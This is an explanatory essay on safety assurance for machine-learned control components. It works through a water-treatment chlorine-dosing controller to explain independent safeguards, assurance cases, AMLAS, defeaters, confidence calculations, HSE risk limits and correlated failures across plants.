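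Confinement works less well when the plant has no safe state to return to. A train can usually stop and an aircraft can at least circle, but a water works can't simply stop dosing. *How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?* (2020) notes that American utilities must keep a detectable chlorine residual throughout their pipes, and that large doses create unwanted by-products and affect taste and smell. The fallback therefore has to keep treating the water properly. If the owner bought the learned controller because the conventional one can't handle storms, falling back on the conventional one will fail in the same storms, and the only option left is to cut off the supply.

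The monitor may also need to solve the same problem as the component it checks. In the parking system that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance studied, the emergency brake acts when the object detector finds an obstacle too close to the car. That detector is a neural network, and if it misses a pedestrian, the brake doesn't act, however simple and well tested the braking logic is. A radar that measures distance without recognising objects would be more independent, but it might also stop the car for a drifting plastic bag. Zheng and colleagues point out that some other properties can't be monitored because they depend on hidden physical conditions or future events, or take too long to calculate.

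A safeguard can also cause harm by acting when it isn't needed. *Toward 'verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017) studied a working small-scale treatment plant in Singapore whose controllers can shut it down when readings look dangerous. Restarting the plant took so much time and effort that the researchers wanted to estimate how often shutdowns would occur. False alarms can also lead people to disable a safeguard. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch off Auto GCAS, which automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground. Its developers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. They had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, they set the system to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible.

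Suppose the shut-off at the works trips needlessly once in five years, and one such trip in 1,000 leads to a death because a fire crew has no water. That is 2×10^-4 deaths a year, ten times the tolerable frequency of an overdose. A covered reservoir holding several hours' supply of treated water would remove most of this risk, because the town would still have water while staff checked the alarm.

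## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

By now the owner of the works might have a test record, a proof about the dose, a failure calculation for the shut-off and a supplier's statement that competent people built the controller. None of these shows by itself that the town is safe enough. An assurance case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many industries call it a safety case.

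### From a claim down to the evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes a fact, such as a test log, and an argument as the reason the evidence supports the claim. Smaller claims support larger ones, so the case forms a tree with evidence at the tips. Engineers draw this tree in one of two common notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence uses those three words, while Goal Structuring Notation calls them goals, strategies and solutions and adds boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. The choice of notation matters much less than the wording of the top claim.

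The top claim should name the controller version, the site, the operating conditions, the harm and the limit on how often that harm occurs, so that it is clear what would disprove it. "The controller is safe" is too vague for this. At the works, the claim might read: "While version 4 of the dosing controller runs at this works, with the river inside the operating domain and the shut-off using its own sensor, the controller causes an overdose no more than 2×10^-5 times a year."

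Four subclaims support it:

- The controller fails dangerously no more than 0.1 times a year.
- The operator catches at least nine failures in ten.
- The shut-off fails on no more than 1.5×10^-3 of demands.
- Sensor faults cause no more than 5 percent of the controller's failures, and no more than one in 100 of those faults also affects the shut-off's sensor.

The first three figures multiply to 1.5×10^-5 overdoses a year. Sensor faults that also defeat the shut-off add 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 5×10^-6, which brings the total to the limit of 2×10^-5. But the top claim could be false even if all four subclaims are true, for instance if the operator and the shut-off both tend to fail during power cuts. The case therefore needs a further claim, that the safeguards share no other weakness and that the controller has no other route to an overdose. Stating this claim lets critics challenge it.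 In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter assurance cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call such a claim a side claim. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and side claims are.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The subclaim about the controller is the hardest to support, because the usual evidence for software depends on written requirements. The University of York developed the AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for this part of the case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six stages. In each stage, engineers produce documents and write a piece of the argument by filling in the blanks of a standard pattern. The last column below applies the stages to the works.

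| Stage | What it produces | How it can fail at the works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A description of the component, its role and its surroundings, and the safety requirements it must meet | The hazard analysis omits oscillating doses, so no later stage looks for them |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, with reasons to think they are the right ones | The requirement limits the average error in the dose, which hides large errors in storms |
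| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets, a log of how they were made, and validation results | The records contain few storms, or a faulty sensor supplied some of them |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results | Developers try hundreds of models on the same test data and keep the luckiest |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests and any proofs, with a justification of the data used | The test storms also appeared in the training data |
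| 6. Deployment | A list of assumptions about the plant, a check of its hardware and software, and integration tests | A new turbidity meter gives slightly different readings from the old one |

The meaning of "safe" can easily get lost in Stage 2. Paterson and colleagues use the example of software that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. It must detect a sign correctly in 95 percent of video frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At 25 frames a second, a 1 percent error rate could mean a false stop sign every four seconds, so the requirement makes sense only if the car waits for the same result in several frames.

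The example then replaces all three requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Paterson and colleagues warn that one threshold can rarely capture safety, and they require the developer to show that a model with this score still meets the original three requirements, which is hard to show from a single score. For the dosing controller, a limit on consecutive wrong doses would address the hazard more directly than any average.

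In stage 3, engineers check whether the data are relevant to the plant, accurate, complete and balanced. Complete data cover every listed condition, and balanced data have enough examples of each kind of case. In the car example, the pictures came from Germany but the car was for British roads, so the team had to remove signs that Britain doesn't use. The team also had too few pictures of heavy rain and added synthetic ones. Engineers at the works would need to make the same checks on records from another river, and the quality of any synthetic storms would be limited by that of the simulator.

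The data for stage 5 follow different rules. Someone independent of the developers collects them, and they should include a disproportionate number of difficult cases, chosen by someone trying to make the model fail.

Later stages often send engineers back to earlier ones. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify a tissue sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased area. The team hadn't listed this hazard during design and found it only once the system was in clinical use, so they had to reopen the hazard analysis from stage 1.

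AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. If the dosing controller had learned by trial and error, its developers would need an extension such as the one in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). One team still applied the original method to a trial-and-error system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. AMLAS also covers only the learned component, so the assurance case for the whole plant has to come from elsewhere.

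### A fragment for the dosing controller

The controller is allowed at most 0.1 dangerous failures a year. If false sensor readings account for 5 percent of that limit, 0.095 failures a year remain for all other causes. The fragment below, in which all the evidence is invented, combines a proof for ordinary water conditions with tests for storms to support the claim that the controller stays within the smaller limit.

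| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Given correct readings, version 4 fails dangerously no more than 0.095 times a year |
| Subclaim A | It fails in no more than 9.5 percent of severe storms |
| Evidence for A | A simulator replayed 30 recorded storms with no dangerous failure |
| Subclaim B | In all other water, its doses keep the residual inside the band |
| Evidence for B | A proof that limits the dose, and laboratory measurements showing that a written formula predicts chlorine demand closely enough |
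| Subclaim C | Severe storms arrive no more than once a year on average |
| Evidence for C | Fifty years of river records |
| Side claim | Whenever the formula fails, the water counts as a severe storm |
| Defeater | The developer split the plant's records at random, one reading at a time, so the model had trained on readings taken minutes before and after those in the test |
| Answer | The works repeated the test with 30 storms from other plants, which the developer had never received, and again found no dangerous failure |
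| Remaining doubt | Other rivers may use up chlorine differently in a storm |

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. The one in the table is an undercutting defeater, because it shows only that the test couldn't establish whether the controller is bad. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of version 4 halving the dose in a real storm.

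To judge how much a piece of evidence is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, for evidence e and claim c, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The score for a piece of evidence is close to 1 if the evidence is strong and close to 0 if it is worthless. Suppose a controller gets through 30 unseen storms. A good controller that fails in one storm in 1,000 would do this 97 percent of the time, while a bad one that fails in one storm in five would do it about 0.1 percent of the time, so the score is above 0.99. If the bad controller had trained on those storms and had a 90 percent chance of getting through all 30, the score would be about 0.04. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades to calculated scores, and an assessor can get most of the benefit by asking whether a bad controller would have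 passed too.

The answer to the defeater must also be strong enough to support the original claim. If the works had kept back three of its own storms and tested the controller on them, three successes would have ruled out only failure rates above 63 percent. Replacing the large, flawed test with this small, sound one would have left the claim with almost no support.

An engineer can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the case. Some doubt always remains. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case when people have searched thoroughly for doubts, no credible doubt would change the conclusion, and someone has examined each remaining doubt and made a conscious decision about it. The doubt about other rivers doesn't yet meet that standard. A chemist should compare how the rivers behave in storms before anyone accepts that doubt. The side claim also needs work,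 since ammonia from a farm spill could make the formula fail on a calm day.

### Why the evidence cannot simply be added up

The fragment contains a proof, a test result, some measurements and several judgements, but the number of items alone is not a good reason for confidence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes labelling every condition that a guarantee depends on with the kind of evidence that supports it.

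| Label | What supports the condition | Example in the fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A mathematical proof | The dose never leaves its permitted range |
| Empirical | Data, with statistical uncertainty | The 30 replayed storms |
| Engineering | An assumption backed by review, testing or experience | The simulator's equations suit this contact tank |
| Organisational | A recorded decision by someone with authority | The chief engineer approved the definition of a severe storm |

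In Tan's scheme, only a proof fully settles its condition. The other kinds of evidence satisfy a condition "with stated evidence", and no common scale ranks them. A proof about a narrow property isn't necessarily worth more than a statistic about a broad one. The chief engineer's signature shows who accepted the definition but doesn't establish that it is right.

Tan tried the scheme on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written design program passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses looked favourable. But the evidence that a finer calculation would give the same stresses fell short of the standard set in advance, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing. The works should treat its simulated storms the same way, because 30 good results don't make up for a simulator that nobody has compared with real storm water.

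Strong evidence for one claim can't compensate for weak evidence for another when the argument needs both. If the claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. The fragment needs four claims (subclaims A, B and C and the side claim), so an assessor who is 95 percent sure of each is only 81 percent sure of the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that even a small, seven-component piece of a safety case needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component to reach 95 percent overall. They doubt that anyone can justify such figures for judgements about the future.

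Assessors who can't justify assuming that an argument's claims are independent can add up their doubts about each claim instead. If each of four claims has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20 percent, however the claims are related.

A shared error does more damage when two pieces of evidence support the *same* claim. Suppose the works also runs the simulator in ordinary water to support subclaim B, and the proof and the simulator each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If they were independent, both would be wrong 0.25 percent of the time. But they may use the same formula for chlorine demand. If that formula has a 2 percent chance of being badly wrong, so does the combined evidence, which is eight times what the owner had assumed. More simulations won't reduce that risk, but new laboratory measurements might.

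The same caution applies to asking several AI models to check the case. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different companies.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence for a whole case. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Bloomfield and Rushby report that every one gave implausible results when details of its inventors' own examples were changed. It seems wiser to calculate where a defensible model exists, as it does for the number of storms, and to describe the other doubts in words. In *CUBICS* (2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp observe that industry already combines statistics for selected parts with qualitative reasoning for the rest. They also keep a separate reliability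 estimate for each situation, because a single failure rate can hide weak performance and missing data.

### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer of the dosing case could start with the data. The supplier should provide a table of conditions, including combinations such as water that is both cold and cloudy, with the number of separate events in each. Empty rows are more informative than the total number of events because they show where the controller will be extrapolating.

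Whether the test set is independent depends on how people handled it, which a results table won't show. The reviewer should find out who collected the storm data, who could open the files and how often the developers saw a score. If the developers adjusted the model after each failed attempt, the "unseen" storms gradually became training data.

Every document also has to concern the same version of the controller, because a proof about version 3 is worth little once version 4 is setting the dose. The test log, the proof and the approval should carry the same version number as the file on the plant's computer, and the reviewer should check that file directly.

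*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that product tests can't justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the organisation behind them. Results for one version don't carry over to the next unless someone controls what changes between them. A fault in the test equipment can produce a good score. Commercial pressure can weaken safeguards if nobody has the authority to refuse, and an incompetent team may not notice these problems. The case under review concerned a large language model, but the same weaknesses could undermine the dosing case just as easily. At the works, the reviewer should ask whether a water chemist and an operator helped to write the case, and who can stop the deployment.

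A supplier that pays for the assessment and hopes to sell 43 controllers has an interest in the outcome, so the works should choose the reviewer itself and pay the same fee whatever the result. It could also commission a countercase, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. A countercase is easier to write than the original case, because one strong defeater is enough to undermine the original.

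These doubts need a lasting record. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often poorly. It proposes a standard card that records who found the problem and how, which version it affects, why it matters, how it was answered, what risk remains and what should reopen the question. For the leaked storms, the card would name the random split and require a new check whenever the developer retrains the model. The researchers have tried the cards on only two example systems. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies the doubts found in published cases, which can give reviewers ideas about what to look for.

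### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the military had outsourced the case to the aircraft's manufacturer for several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation even though 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with.

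Hiring an independent adviser didn't prevent this. The extract from *The Nimrod Review* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and assigns part of the blame to QinetiQ, the independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases had encouraged "paper safety". They were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that the aircraft was safe rather than to find out why it might not be. The last fault reflects confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Assurance cases are prone to it because their writers start from the conclusion they hope to reach. Haddon-Cave warned that the diagrams can make it worse. Some he saw were yards long, and their complexity gave false comfort.

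He still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted them to be renamed "risk cases", kept short and easy to understand, and written by the organisation that runs the equipment, with a major role for operators and maintainers. Bloomfield and Rushby would counter the same bias more rigorously, by requiring people to search for defeaters throughout development. They note that outside reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive late.

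These two remedies conflict. A deductive argument with a detailed card for every doubt could easily become a document that nobody at the Nimrod's base would have read. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, similarly worries that turning these arguments into formal logic might shrink their audience without improving them. At the works, the top claim, the subclaims and the unresolved doubts should fit on two pages that an operator can follow, with the proofs and cards filed behind them.

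Nobody has good evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, acknowledge that empirical evidence is scarce and hard to produce, but add that practitioners mostly consider the cases effective. This approval is weak support, because the people who write safety cases have reasons to believe in them. In *Safety Cases*, researchers at the University of York, where much of the method was developed, ask which kinds of study could settle the question.

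Standards for safety-critical software, the main alternative, are no better supported. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether such standards work, despite aviation's good record. Counting accidents won't settle the question for water works, because overdoses at the tolerable frequency are too rare for their rates to be compared.

Testing whether reviewers find mistakes would be more practical. Before relying on a reviewer, the owner could give them a copy of the dosing case with the leaked storms put back in and see whether they notice.

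## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

Once a reviewer has accepted the assurance case, the owner of the works knows how often the learned controller might cause an overdose, but still has to decide whether to accept that risk. The owner first names the alternative, then compares both options on the same hazards, checks the risk against the tolerable limit, and finally weighs the gains. The gains come last because a large saving can make an intolerable risk look reasonable.

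### Naming the alternative and comparing the risks

The right alternative is whatever the works would otherwise use, which could be the present controller, an operator who sets the dose by hand, or simpler software that the works doesn't own yet. In a fictional example from CISA, a company considering AI to predict generator failures sets its measures of success beforehand, including 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. Writing down such figures makes it harder to redefine success after a disappointing trial.

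Suppose the works now uses a flow-proportional controller, and the learned one would save $200,000 a year in chemicals and staff time. If adding a temperature correction to the old controller would save $140,000 of that, the learned controller would save only $60,000 a year more. The rest of the example assumes that engineers looked for such an upgrade and found none.

Both options should be compared with the same safeguards in place. If the works installs a second sensor along with the learned controller, overdoses will become rarer, but the old controller might have done just as well with that sensor.

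The owner also has to compare the options hazard by hazard, because a controller that halves underdoses but doubles overdoses might look neutral in a single total. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the British Health and Safety Executive's account of how it makes decisions about risk, notes that reducing one risk often creates or increases another. It also warns that historical records from a short period may contain no typical accidents, while those from a long period may include accidents that happened under conditions that no longer exist.

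Even good records may not show which option is safer. Suppose flow-proportional controllers at similar plants have run for 300 controller-years with six dangerous failures, or 0.02 a year, while the learned controller has run for 30 with none. A controller that failed as often as the old ones would have a 55 percent chance of running that long without a dangerous failure, so the owner can't yet claim that the learned controller is safer. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it fails no more than 0.02 times a year would take 150 controller-years without a failure. The case for deploying it therefore has to rest on the tolerable limit and on the safeguards that keep the plant within it.

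### Checking the limit before the gains

HSE sorts risks into three regions. Risks in the highest region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. People may tolerate risks in the middle region for the sake of the benefits, as long as the owner keeps them as low as is reasonably practicable. Risks in the lowest region are broadly acceptable and usually need no further action.

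For a member of the public, HSE puts the upper boundary at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and the lower one at 1 in a million. For major industrial sites, it also sets a limit for large accidents: one that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE calls these figures guidelines, and the limit for large accidents may not suit other kinds of hazard, so a water company can use it only as a reference point.

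A system can meet the limit on risk to each person and still exceed the limit on large accidents. Suppose the works supplies 50,000 people and an overdose would kill one in 1,000 of them, or 50 people. If the shut-off shares the controller's sensor, overdoses could happen about 5×10^-4 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. Each resident's chance of dying would then be 5×10^-7 a year, which is broadly acceptable. But overdoses could happen two and a half times as often as HSE's limit allows for accidents that kill 50 people.

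A comparison with the old controller would not have revealed this problem, because the old controller corrects its dose using the same sensor. The plant needs a second sensor whichever controller it runs.

### When to insist on a proof

The owner must also decide what kind of evidence can show that the plant meets the limit. A workable rule is to require a formal proof when the claim about the component is stricter than testing can support, no independent protection layer can meet the target instead, and engineers can specify the property to be proved. If the first two conditions hold but engineers can't specify the property, the owner should reduce the component's authority until a weaker claim is enough, or not deploy it. The table applies the rule to five cases.

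| Component | Can testing support the claim? | Can an independent layer meet the target? | Can engineers specify the property? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing controller, with a shut-off that has its own sensor | Yes, with 30 controller-years | Yes | Yes | Rely on tests; a proof is a bonus |
| Dosing controller with only the operator behind it | No, it would need 15,000 controller-years | No | Yes, but the river is hard to model | Require a proof, or add a shut-off |
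| Aircraft collision avoidance as the last safeguard | No | No | Yes | Require a proof |
| Camera that alone decides whether a train stops for a person | No | No | No | Reduce its authority, or leave it out |
| Demand forecast that advises grid operators | Usually | Often | Partly | Rely on tests |

The rule is hardest to apply to the controller that has only an operator as backup. A proof about its dose doesn't cover false sensor readings or unfamiliar water. To meet the target by proof alone, engineers would have to prove a property of the water itself, using a model of the river that they don't have. The rule should therefore require the property to cover the whole safety claim, including the sensors and the environment. If engineers can't model those well enough, the owner should treat the property as one that nobody can specify, which in practice means buying a shut-off.

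Giving the system less authority can change whether the evidence is enough to deploy it. If a separate device limits the chlorine dose to a harmless level, the controller can't poison anyone, though the risk of underdosing still needs its own calculation. Similarly, a railway could use the camera only to alert the driver, provided the driver keeps to a speed that would be safe without it.

What the rule allows also depends heavily on the safety target. If a self-driving car only has to match the human death rate, about 275 million miles without a death would be enough evidence, and the fleet's owner wouldn't need a proof. If it has to meet the aviation target of 10^-9 failures an hour, no fleet could drive far enough. Nobody could prove the car safe either, because nobody can specify everything its cameras should recognise, so the rule would keep it off the road. People who disagree about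 whether these cars need a proof may be disagreeing about how safe the cars have to be.

### Weighing the gains

The controller at the works has run for 30 controller-years without a dangerous failure, so an assessor can claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails dangerously no more than 0.1 times a year on average. Suppose an overdose would cost $100 million in medical care, compensation, replacement water and everything else the owner can put a price on. The bounded loss is this cost multiplied by the highest overdose rate the evidence allows, or $10 million a year.

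| Arrangement | Overdoses a year, at most | Bounded loss a year | Less than the $200,000 gain? | Within the limit of 2×10^-5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off with its own sensor | 2×10^-5 | $2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Shut-off sharing the controller's sensor | 5×10^-4 | About $50,000 | Yes | No, 25 times too high |
| Operator only | 0.01 | $1 million | No | No, 500 times too high |

The shared sensor shows why the owner has to check the limit on overdose frequency before weighing the gains. On cost alone, the owner could reasonably go on without a second sensor, because they would still be at least $150,000 a year ahead. But the cost test would allow one overdose every 500 years ($200,000 ÷ $100 million = 0.002 a year), which is 100 times the tolerable frequency.

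The cost test also depends on the price put on an overdose, and many people would find $100 million far too low if one killed 50 people. At $1 billion, the shared sensor would fail the cost test too, with a bounded loss of about $500,000 a year. The shut-off with its own sensor would still pass easily, at $20,000 a year. A decision is much easier to defend if a tenfold change in the price would not alter it.

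Meeting the limit doesn't end the owner's duty to reduce the risk. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of the same guidance from Britain's pipeline operators, writes this as a formula. The owner may reject a measure only if

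costs ÷ benefits > DF,

where DF, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1 and depends on the circumstances. If a second sensor costs $20,000 a year and reduces the bounded loss by $50,000, the ratio is 0.4, so the owner should buy it whatever the factor. With a factor of 10, chosen here for illustration, the owner would have to pay up to $500,000 a year for it. Once the sensor is in place, the same factor would justify spending no more than $20,000 a year to remove the remaining $2,000 of bounded loss.

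Safeguards can themselves put other people at risk. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another HSE document, says that if a measure transfers risk to other people, the added risk should count against its benefits. The shut-off transfers risk whenever it cuts off the supply to a hospital or a fire crew. The calculation should therefore include the price of a reservoir that keeps them supplied.

### Why the losses are bounds

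The loss of $1 million a year in the last row of the table is based on the highest failure rate that 30 clean years can't rule out. The true rate may be far lower, so an owner shouldn't budget for that loss. A controller that fails once in 1,000 years would almost certainly produce the same clean record, and with only the operator as backup, it would cost $10,000 a year on average. The Open University teaches that the actual risk is probably well below such an upper bound and could be zero, but is unlikely to be above it.

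Calculating an expected loss requires a view about which failure rates are likely. If the owner starts by giving every rate the same weight, as Littlewood and Strigini did, the average rate after 30 clean years is 1 ÷ 30, or 0.033 a year. The expected loss without the shut-off is then about $333,000 a year, which is a third of the bound but still more than the gain. An owner who was already very confident that failures are rare could get a much smaller figure.

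More clean operation lowers the bound even if the controller doesn't change. After 150 clean controller-years, the bounded loss without the shut-off would fall to $200,000 a year, equal to the gain, but the plant would still be at 100 times the tolerable limit.

The bound accounts only for the limited length of the record. It holds only if the operator catches at least nine failures in ten and future storms resemble those in the record. If the operator catches 59 percent, as the students with an automated aid did in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, the bound on annual loss without the shut-off rises from $1 million to $4.1 million.

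### The charge of a double standard

Some supporters of machine learning argue that critics demand guarantees for learned components that they don't demand elsewhere. Nobody has proved that an operator will choose the right dose, and most conventional control systems run without a proof for the whole plant. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), human error causes more than 90 percent of road crashes, yet studies show that people have little tolerance for machine mistakes. If a learned controller and an operator each cause an overdose once in 50,000 years, residents have little reason to prefer the operator.

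This argument is right that the limit should be the same for everyone. It is weaker on the evidence, because an assessor starts out knowing more about the alternatives to a model, including what a written rule will do in water conditions it hasn't met before. A model used at 43 plants can also make the same mistake at all of them, whereas people make mistakes too, but an operator who is tired at one plant doesn't make operators tired at the others.

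Older methods can also spread a single error widely. K-water's operators used to set chemical doses from a reference table, so a wrong entry could have misled everyone who relied on it, and a fault in conventional software affects every plant that runs it. But a chemist can check a table line by line, which isn't possible for a large trained model.

Conventional software raises a harder objection to the rule for requiring proof. No test can show that flight software meets the aviation target, and its makers don't usually prove that it does. Applied strictly, the rule would ground most airliners. It should therefore accept other evidence that is as strong as a proof, and civil aviation can reasonably claim that its development methods and accident record provide such evidence. Those methods depend on written requirements, so a supplier of learned components can't rely on that record and would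 need to build its own, using methods that suit trained models.

The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, whereas the practice has often been to investigate after accidents. They don't ask the public to trust machine learning in general. Their position doesn't require a lower standard for conventional equipment, and an owner who finds that the old controller was never properly assessed should assess it too.

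### Whether delay costs lives

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled American road deaths in 500 scenarios to see the effect of holding back self-driving cars until they are nearly perfect. In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve with use until they are about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and also in the short term in most scenarios.

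The result depends on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving. In the first scenario, the early cars become nearly perfect five years before the late ones go on sale. If developers could learn as much from simulation and supervised testing, waiting for a safe car would take less time and fewer people would die during the wait. Kalra doesn't recommend releasing cars as soon as they are slightly better than people, because a backlash after one crash could halt the industry. She thinks the right time is probably somewhere between then and when they are nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and says he had no influence on the research.

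In 2017, RAND found no accepted way to tell whether a self-driving car was safer than a human driver. The driving record since then is enough to largely answer that question for injuries, but not for deaths. This strengthens the case against delaying deployment for the fleets that produced the record, but not for a new developer with no record of its own.

The argument applies poorly to the water works. A dosing controller with fixed parameters doesn't improve with use, and the old version's record isn't automatically evidence that a retrained version is safe. More importantly, the present controller isn't known to be hurting anyone, so delay costs money rather than lives. Waiting three years would forgo $600,000 in savings. On cost alone, that is worthwhile only if the extra evidence reduces the total chance of a $100 million overdose by more than 0.6 percentage points. With the independent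 shut-off, the chance over 20 years is at most 0.04 percent, so waiting can't recover the lost savings. Without the shut-off, the evidence is consistent with a chance as high as 18 percent, and waiting might easily be worth the money.

The answer would be different in a town where hand dosing fails in every storm and people fall ill. There, the owner should count the illnesses that a better controller would prevent during each year of delay. The easiest way to shorten the delay may be to install the shut-off first, since 30 controller-years of evidence would then be enough.

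### Irreversible harm and who bears the risk

An owner who weighs only total harm against total benefit ignores how they are distributed. The chemical engineers' professional body, IChemE, publishes a *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, which notes that one group may receive the benefits while another faces the harm. At the works, the company saves $200,000 a year and 50,000 residents drink the water. Even if the company passed on the whole saving, each resident would gain $4 a year. The residents also can't easily choose another supplier.

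The highest risk of death that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers tolerable is ten times lower for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them than for workers. HSE also requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. Under a court judgment that HSE quotes, the owner has to show that the sacrifice needed to avert a risk is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so residents don't have to prove that the controller is dangerous.

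The main objection to precaution is that it can prolong an existing danger by delaying the remedy. If the present controller underdoses in storms, refusing to replace it also puts residents at risk, and a death from untreated water is as irreversible as one from chlorine. Under the definition of the precautionary principle that HSE quotes, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent harm, and a better controller might be one of those measures.

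HSE's method avoids some of this difficulty. HSE invokes the principle only when there is good reason to believe serious harm might occur and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary assessment. Analysts then assume a credible bad case and design for it. At the works, the engineers could assume the controller fails in every severe storm, about once a year. If the operator catches nine failures in ten, the shut-off could fail on no more than one demand in 5,000 (2×10^-4), even before the engineers allow for shared sensor faults. If the works can build such a shut-off, it can deploy the controller without first settling how the controller behaves in storms.

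Used this way, precaution determines who must provide the evidence and how bad a case the safeguards must handle, without requiring a ban. It also requires someone to speak for the people at risk, and the National Academies suggest the review boards that approve experiments on human subjects as a model. A water company could give residents and local doctors seats on such a board before using the controller on their supply.

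### What one operator cannot see

An owner can complete all four steps correctly and still miss a risk that exists only across many plants. Suppose 43 plants run the same controller and each averages 2×10^-5 overdoses a year. If the overdoses are independent, two plants will have one in the same year about once in three million years. If every overdose comes from a fault in the shared model that affects all the plants together, all 43 towns will have an overdose at the same time about once in 50,000 years, at a cost of $4.3 billion. The average total loss is $86,000 a year in both cases, and each owner's calculation is the same.

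Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports on a study by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that describes two ways AI systems can fail together. Concentration risk comes from depending on the same supplier, model or cloud service. If one supplier's servers fail, every controller that needs them stops. Correlation risk arises when different products make similar mistakes because their developers used similar data or assumptions. Two rival dosing models fitted to the same public records could both underdose in the same kind of algal bloom. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen or what they cost.

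In *Load-Bearing*, the Carnegie paper of December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues describe the same danger in national infrastructure. Private investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, and infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs the power, water and telecommunications that it increasingly helps to run. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people who can step in or reverse a decision. The paper builds on *Cloud Reassurance* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2024), which examined dependence on a few cloud providers. Pendleton and colleagues say several large outages have since demonstrated the risks they foresaw.

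Their main practical recommendation is to put safeguards in place now, before reversal becomes too costly or difficult. They compare the present to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. The comparison is persuasive for a single facility. The owner can demand a fallback and a second sensor before signing a contract. Once the old controller is gone and the staff who understood it have retired, the supplier has most of the bargaining power.

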